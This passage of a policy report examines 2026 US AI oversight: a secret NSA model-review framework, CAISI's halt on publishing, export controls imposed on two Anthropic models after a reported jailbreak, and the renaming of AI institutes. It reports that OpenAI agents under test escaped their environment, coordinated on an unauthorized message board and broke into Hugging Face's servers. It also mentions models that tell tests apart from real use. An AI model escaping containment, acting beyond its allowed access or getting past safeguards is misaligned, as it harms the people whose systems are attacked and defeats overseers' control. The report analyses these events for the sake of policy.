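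The definition differs from the critics' picture in one respect: it depends on what a model can do, regardless of who directs it. A model that hacks on its own initiative is covered just as much as one that hacks for a foreign spy. A case of the first kind arose in July 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, OpenAI models escaped their environment during internal testing and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two evaluation groups that OpenAI invited to investigate, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that some 700 of them had joined the attack.

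A good cyber benchmark would probably have shown that these models were capable of such an attack. But examiners measure capability by asking a model to break into a system and recording whether it succeeds. They would need a different test to find out whether it would break in without being asked. The timing is also a problem, because the 30 days of access come before a release, and these models did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. OpenAI could have brought them to the government earlier, since the framework allows for models under development, but the order did not direct it to do so before running risky experiments.

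Three days after signing the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on speeding up the security agencies' use of AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that it directs those agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The last two requirements concern misalignment or something very close to it. The White House therefore noticed the problem while thinking in terms of national security, but left controllability out of the review of models that everyone else would use.

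### From public reports to an unpublished framework

Before the order, the government had made some of its model testing public. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) puts the number of CAISI's evaluations at more than forty. As recently as May 1, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. But it had no general duty to publish. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements giving the government access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

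On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause on public reports while agencies implement the order. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes it simply as an instruction to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. If the instruction was a pause, it appears to have lasted months, because a November 8 Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes the unit as having stopped publishing its research.

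The halt had at least one exception. In July, CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

The agencies' deadline for the framework was August 1. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official conceded that the material was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three sources, reported that the White House had decided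 not to publish the framework at all and to give details only to companies taking part in the process. Officials briefed industry representatives the same day. Semafor reported that they also told the companies they would hold a public event later in the month to promote the framework.

Information is being withheld in three ways, only one of which is classification. The order makes the benchmark classified. The framework is unclassified, but officials have chosen not to release it. CAISI's reports stopped because of an instruction, and nobody has suggested that their contents were classified when CAISI was publishing them. Hickok wrote in June that the public could not get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. That is very likely true of the benchmark. A request for the framework had a better chance, and Protect Democracy tried to obtain it that way.

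On August 7 Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's full text and legal authority, and for the names of the companies that had joined or been invited. It also asked for the terms, members and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched on July 14. After receiving no documents, the group sued on September 1. It told the court that it was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold.

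The science office released 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything in them blacked out except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. In September the government reached an agreement with the group over the lawsuit. But by early November the National Cyber Director's office had declined in writing to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Unless someone classifies the framework, the office will need an exemption other than the one for classified matters.

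Control over CAISI also moved toward the White House that autumn. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News.

### What leaked about the framework

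The order's text is public, and the White House has confirmed that the framework exists and is unclassified. Almost everything else outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended meetings or saw drafts in the summer, and officials may have changed it since.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the version companies saw on August 4 defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but did not clearly define "state of the art". "National security risks" is broader than the order's "advanced cyber capabilities" and might include biological weapons. But Campus Technology describes the test as state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities, which would leave the order's definition unchanged. Without the text, there is no way to tell which description is right.

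The accounts agree that the framework excluded open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. The exclusion is hard to explain by an excessive focus on security. If the framework's drafters had considered only adversaries, open-weight models would have been among the first they covered, since nobody can recall them once an attacker has a copy.

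Developers' influence is one possible explanation for the framework's limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Campus Technology, also drawing on Politico, reports that the three companies asked for freedom to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. An A/B test compares how different groups of users respond to different versions of a product. The request could be innocent, since a 30-day review of every small variation would be unworkable. Still, the companies under review helped decide what the review would cover while Congress and the public had not seen the draft. None of these reports shows that the companies asked for the open-model exclusion, and all three sell closed models, so they had little obvious reason to want it.

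### What the critics wanted published

Members of both parties and groups with very different politics objected, many of them in national-security terms. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on June 26, before the framework existed. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role and worried about foreign theft of technology. He wanted CAISI to keep publishing because its reports had shown American businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models and because open findings help American researchers compete. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was blunter than the letter, in which he asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

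In an August 3 letter, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, asked the administration nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). They too cited competition with China, arguing that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may choose a Chinese one. But they also supported action on "misalignment in the models themselves", which section 3 does not mention. Gillibrand later co-sponsored the October bill that would require Pentagon contractors to report unprompted behavior by their models.

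In an August 13 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". Its July report on Kimi K3 was about the model's cyber capabilities. By Khanna's account, the government narrowed what it told the public even about a rival's models, and even though a security agency might be expected to care about political manipulation by a foreign state.

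The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that evaluations exist so that someone other than the developer can vouch for a model, and that a hidden evaluation can't do this. It asked how people would know that a model had no major misalignment problem and no substantial risk of loss of control. Publishing the framework might reveal that nobody had checked for either, because the order does not require it. Cato also asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the resulting damage if the government had approved the model. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected that the public could not judge the benchmarks' quality or relevance.

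Hickok and De Mooy both published their articles in the online journal Tech Policy Press. Hickok compared the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes criteria and courts can eventually examine the records. De Mooy accepted that security review before release is reasonable and set out what the government would have to disclose for the process to be fair. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), or ARI, and 27 other organizations wrote to Trump, warning that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

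The table sets out what each wanted the public to see and what they were willing to leave secret.

| Critic | Wanted made public | Willing to leave secret |
|---|---|---|
| Budd | CAISI's research on frontier models | Whatever could not be published |
| Five Democratic senators | Standards for restricting a model; legal authorities; responsible officials; any role for outside experts; appeals; how officials record changes they ask developers to make | Material for a classified annex |
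| Khanna | Reasons for the halt to CAISI's reports and for the removal of documents on its testing agreements; plans to test Chinese models for propaganda | Not discussed |
| Cato Institute | Definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art"; evaluation criteria | Details that could help a cyberattack |
| AI Now Institute | Objected to hidden benchmarks, evaluations and participants | Not discussed |
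| Hickok | A public evaluation standard; faulted the lack of unclassified reports to Congress | Saw a reason to classify the benchmark |
| De Mooy | Kinds of capability that trigger review; time limits; criteria for partners; yearly statistics; prompt notice of restrictions | Specific technical findings and test methods |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation and allies | The framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details | Portions that security or confidentiality requires |
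| Protect Democracy | The framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority | The benchmark and threshold |

None of the critics in the table asked for the test questions. Ibrahim comes closest, since judging a benchmark's quality is difficult without seeing some of it. Most of the others were willing to let the technical core stay secret. The usual defense of secrecy is about that core, which hardly any of these critics asked to see.

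### What publication would give an attacker

The argument for secrecy is good but limited. Campus Technology gives the plainest version, which is that malicious actors could use detailed offensive benchmarks to evaluate or improve their own systems. Someone training a model to break into networks needs a way to measure progress, and the NSA's test would be an excellent one. Hickok adds that a foreign intelligence service could use the test to work out which exploits the US government can and can't detect.

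A Semafor opinion column made a different argument. It said that no laboratory or agency can yet certify a model as safe, so the real use of the review is to give the government a head start on what is coming. If that helps American hackers as well as American defenders, the column argued, the government would want to keep it private anyway. This may well be an accurate account of what the NSA gets from the arrangement, but it weakens the claim that the review protects the public, because a model's 30 days with the government may not show whether it is safe to release.

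Secrecy also keeps test scores meaningful. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and the score would then show only that the model had learned those questions. If the questions reached the public internet, they could end up in training data by accident. Models already distinguish some tests from real use, and familiar questions would make that easier.

These arguments apply very unevenly to the things the government is withholding.

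| Withheld item | Would release help an attacker? | What officials could release |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Yes. They are practice material, and a task based on an unfixed software flaw is close to a usable attack | Retired questions, once vendors have fixed the flaws |
| Threshold | A little. A pass mark means little without the test, but a full description would show what the NSA can measure | A rough public screen |
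| Criteria for coverage | Hardly at all | The kinds of ability that count, the meaning of "state of the art" and the treatment of open models |
| List of participants | Developers' names, no. Partners' names, to some extent | Developers' names and the eligibility rules for partners |
| Results | It depends on the detail | The outcome and the general level of ability, without methods |
| Aggregate counts | No | Models reviewed, length of reviews and outcomes |

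Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test questions, and officials could keep those secret while publishing the software that runs and scores the test. A declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the court summarizes Jake Taylor's argument for public and standardized testing tools, and credits him with establishing CAISI.

The threshold is harder to make public. De Mooy compares it with export controls on encryption, where the government for decades published the key length at which a product came under control but kept its methods of assessment classified. But developers don't choose a model's hacking ability the way engineers choose a key length, and they may not know it until the model is finished and tested. The nearest public equivalent is the amount of computing used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the earlier federal rule. De Mooy admits that this is only a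 rough screen. A developer can stay just under the threshold, and further training that uses little computing can make a model considerably more capable afterward. A public screen would at least tell developers when to expect the NSA to contact them, and the classified test could still make the final determination.

The list of participants includes developers and trusted partners, which need separate treatment. The AI Now Institute's page already names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as companies taking part, and a foreign spy would already know that OpenAI has advanced models. Trusted partners have access to a powerful model before its release, and some may guard that access less well than the developer does, so a full list would help a thief choose a target. Protect Democracy asked for the identity of participants, and the government has a respectable reason to withhold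 the partners' names. That reason doesn't extend to the rules for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the standards agency NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does. Rejected applicants could then at least see which criteria they had failed to meet, and favoritism would be easier to detect.

A precise account of how a model broke into a particular kind of system could help an attacker, but a statement that the model performed at the level of a skilled professional would help much less. The government seems able to tell these apart. In July it published the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent attempts at offensive hacking. That finding is useful to attackers because anyone can download an open-weight model, and Khanna's letter treats Kimi K3 as one. Officials must have judged that the value of the warning outweighed the risk.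 One could reply that results for an American model, unlike those for a Chinese one, reveal something about American strength. That is a real reason for secrecy, but it is different from keeping useful information from attackers.

Private organizations disclosed much more after the attack on Hugging Face than the government has about its model review. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own lengthy analysis. Protect Democracy pointed out to the court that the companies now trying to prevent a similar attack cannot find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

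Statistics about the review are far less sensitive than its test questions. If the NSA announced that it had reviewed nine models in a year, taken an average of 20 days and asked for changes to two of them, it would not help hackers, and Congress could see whether the review was having any effect.

Outside reviewers can sometimes check the tests without making them public. The Federation of American Scientists suggests giving the assessment to federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already do classified work and do not depend on AI developers for money. They could catch a badly designed benchmark without revealing its questions. This would not satisfy Cato or the AI Now Institute, because the public would still have to trust a judgment it could not check, but that judgment would at least come from someone other than the official who set the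 standard.

### Did the security framing cause the secrecy?

CAISI allows a comparison over time within one organization, which is rare in this subject. It published evaluations before June 2, and about a week later it was under instructions to stop. According to the Journal, the instruction was linked to the new order. CAISI's job of testing models had not changed in that week. This is better evidence that the security framing reduced publication than anything in the defense acts, in which Congress never ordered publication to stop.

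This is still only one case, and CAISI had other troubles. According to Khanna's letter, one director lost the post after four days in April, reportedly because of the administration's hostility to a former employer, and the next resigned in July after three months. An administration that distrusted the unit might have silenced it under any framing. The July report on Kimi K3 also shows that officials could make exceptions when they wanted to.

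The national-security framing explains less about the August decision to withhold the framework. Officials could have classified it if they thought its release would damage national security, but they left it unclassified. The White House gave Semafor no reasons for withholding it. Cato noted that this silence leaves room for suspicions of cronyism, and Protect Democracy raised the possibility that companies' donations affect how the government treats them, though neither produced evidence of such favoritism in the review. A simpler possibility is that officials wanted to be able to change the rules from case to case, which is easier when outsiders can't compare the rules with the decisions. A consumer safety agency could want that flexibility too. The security setting did give the White House an order that required no public report, with agencies used to working without one in the lead.

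## The export-control order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let foreigners use its two newest models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, and they were not generally available for 18 days.

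### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, a program that lets defenders repair their software before attackers get similar tools. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. The government had helped test those safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to the company, officials knew the release date and did not object.

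By June 11, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought this up on a call with White House officials about another subject, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

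The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The source said officials gave no details and wanted the model down within 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not specify the national-security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

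Officials thought the jailbreak unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, but Anthropic's tests suggested otherwise. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but some outside experts supported its position. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

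### How a letter binds one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most controls on civilian exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, usually through public rules that list items and destinations. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying it now needs a license for certain transactions. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule requires. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

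The June 12 letter required a license before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used that section, an export-control expert told Reuters for *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including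 China and Russia.

The second ground does not fit the order very well. A risk that Russian military intelligence will obtain a model is a reason to keep it from Russia and from anyone likely to pass it on, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadian hospitals and Japanese banks. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

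### What crosses the border when the weights stay home

Anthropic's customers send prompts to a server and get answers, but they never receive the model's weights. So it is not obvious that anything has been exported when a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question.

Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might treat as the export. The model's weights are the easiest case because they are plainly technology, but controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Treating the model's answers as the export is more inventive. The export regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify. That argument supports a ban on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all use only if the model's filters could not be trusted to block those answers.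 The third candidate is access to the running model, which is what Lutnick's letter restricted.

It is also the hardest to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule treats technology as released only when it is revealed to someone, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

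The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability this way, giving it access begins to look like transferring the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A determined engineer can work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as an export of the source code. The comparison is weaker if distillation works much better than reverse engineering, and Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories use distillation to extract capabilities.

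No court decided whether the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made that argument, among others, in a lawsuit filed on June 23. The case was dismissed after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

### Why the law sorts people by nationality

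Export law aims to keep things out of certain foreign countries. People can carry technical knowledge abroad, so the regulations also cover "deemed exports". If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so under the June 12 letter an engineer with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, but a colleague on a work visa could not.

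This can work at a factory, where the employer knows who is in the building, but it does not suit an online service with hundreds of millions of users. The R Street Institute points out that people sign up without giving their nationality and can disguise their location with commercial software.

The Commerce Department did not have to apply the deemed-export rule to the two models. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden administration, said his colleagues had generally exempted emerging technologies from the rule because of its effect on American business. Lutnick's letter expressly included deemed exports. If it had left them out, Anthropic could have tried to block access from foreign locations and kept serving people inside the United States, though some users abroad would have got around the block.

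The rule also affected the people who build the models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories at up to 70 percent and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals shuts out most of the engineers. That conclusion is too strong, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But excluding even a smaller number matters if, as Rozenshtein suggests, it includes researchers Anthropic needed to repair the flaw.

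### A flaw open to anyone

The jailbreak was a way of wording requests that worked no matter who typed them. The letter would have required a license for a French bank's security team trying to repair its own software, but not for an American criminal using the jailbreak. The R Street Institute adds that the order did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

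By contrast, Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that does not depend on the user's nationality. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily others could find the technique.

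In practice, though, the order worked as a recall, and Lutnick seems to have wanted one. Backlist reproduces a post promoting a news story on the dispute, in which Amodei responds to the ban on foreign use by saying, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answers, "That's the point." If the account is right, the Commerce Department did not believe that the danger came only from foreigners, and it used its power over foreign use to take the models away from everyone.

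The way the Commerce Department eased the order supports this reading. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which suggests that the department also considered who would use each model, since Mythos 5 had a small number of known users and Fable 5 was open to the general public. Within two weeks, the department was deciding access mainly by whether it trusted an organization, and it treated an approved company's foreign and American employees alike.

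On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which applies to every user, to block the technique in Amazon's report.

### Framing, or no other power to hand?

Much of the evidence suggests that the nationality rule was the only measure officials could impose quickly. They had first tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort", a remark repeated in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The official added that "our hands were tied". The other security powers would have been no better suited. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the law behind economic sanctions exempts "informational materials", and an order protecting American communications technology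 from foreign adversaries was designed for imports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private, one-off directives like this one.

But some officials were worried about foreign access before anyone reported the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had been giving more organizations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when asked. According to Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, Semafor also reported that officials suspected a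 China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not say on what evidence, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. Sorting users by nationality makes much more sense as a response to these worries than to the jailbreak. The NSA had also settled on export controls before anyone had reported a flaw to fix, which is the best evidence that the security framing influenced the choice of remedy.

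Hostility toward Anthropic is another possible explanation for the order. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the administration too. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without receiving a letter. OpenAI may have been more accommodating, had better political connections, or simply seen what happened to Anthropic.

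The order probably took the form it did more because officials lacked another power than because they believed only foreigners were dangerous. But a version of the critics' claim still holds, because the powers Congress has provided also limit which hazards an official can act on quickly. Lutnick could describe a hacking tool as something that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might acquire. That description would have been much harder to defend if Amazon had found that Fable 5 deceived its overseers or encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The power over emerging technologies is looser, since it requires only that a technology be essential to national security. A determined secretary might stretch it to cover a model that its developer could not control, but it is hard to see how it could cover harm to children.

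### Fast action without published criteria

The government can fairly say that it acted quickly. It went from a warning to a binding order in about a day, and an ordinary rule would have come far too late if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, takes this argument seriously because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread. One official also told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. That would be a reason for delay even if the jailbreak was minor. The experts who signed the open letter objected that the shutdown also took the best models away from defenders.

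The models returned with stronger safeguards. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic says this judgment also covered the old safeguards. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when it was shut down, and the order achieved less than the 99 percent figure suggests.

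Anthropic also made promises to get the models back. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three from Lutnick's June 30 letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department may reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter does not define a breach or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

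Lutnick announced the withdrawal on X, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. BIS does not publish its "is informed" letters, so the public knows the wording of the June 12 letter only because journalists obtained copies. None of these accounts describes the letter as classified. Officials kept their reasoning private without needing to classify it, as with the model-review framework that the White House withheld in August.

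Four House members, two from each party, asked for that reasoning on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether the Department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the requirement. They also asked whether it had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the law on emerging technologies requires. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, so the sensitivity of the technical details was not a good reason to refuse an answer.

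The Commerce Department never said which standard it was using to restrict the models, so Anthropic could not know what it had to disprove. Hoefer distinguishes two possible standards. A government can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the jailbreak's results would have been close to decisive under the first standard but would hardly have mattered under the second. Published criteria would have made clear which standard applied.

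Kessler defended the decision in July, telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. He also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

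Export law allows a more public method. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a holding category in the control list where BIS could publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Such a control would still be a national-security measure and might still treat users differently by nationality, but OpenAI and Google could read it before releasing their next models.

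## Two government AI institutes after their change of name

CAISI, which Kessler said was responsible for assessing the Anthropic models, began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its British counterpart also had "safety" in its name. Both governments dropped the word in 2025, within four months of each other. Britain replaced it with "security" and the United States with "standards and innovation". On misalignment, the British institute ended up with the broader remit, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a security label narrows what government experts study.

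### What the ministers added and removed

Britain set up its institute in November 2023. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

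Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Both men had reasons to play down the change. But if they were right, the institute's focus on security came before the new name and can't have been caused by it.

Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programs in the department were dealing with bias. The letter's main example was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination. Supporting such remedies is not the same as testing frontier models for bias, so the division of labor may have left a gap. On future dangers, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore such risks.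 Misalignment therefore stayed within the remit of the UK institute, which Kyle had just renamed to emphasize security.

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on May 29, 2025, that US officials planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Critics of security framing say that it narrows regulation, whereas Lutnick thought it had served as an excuse for too much regulation. The new center's assigned tasks were nevertheless largely security work.

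| Subject | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Named | Named, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse | Added, with a new team | Not named |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Excluded | No task; Lutnick objected to "censorship" |
| Danger from the model itself | Named in Kyle's letter | Not named |
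| Foreign models | To be tested like any others, open or closed | Singled out, with a search for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries' regulation | Not mentioned | To be resisted where "burdensome and unnecessary" |

Observers disagreed about how much the American change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group ARI, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. The testing of dangerous capabilities did continue, which supports MacKenzie's view. But the rest of the list fits Carvao's reading better, since a safety institute would have little reason to lobby against foreign regulation.

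Misalignment is probably missing from the American list more because of the word "demonstrable" than because of the word "security". In mid-2025 an official could ask a model for help with a cyberattack and record the answer, but a model escaping human control was still mostly a forecast. Lutnick's list introduces the cyber, biological and chemical dangers with "such as", so it doesn't rule out work on misalignment, but the wording suggests that somebody would have to demonstrate the danger first.

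The center has since changed its name again. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes how the department extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles. The mission statement on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

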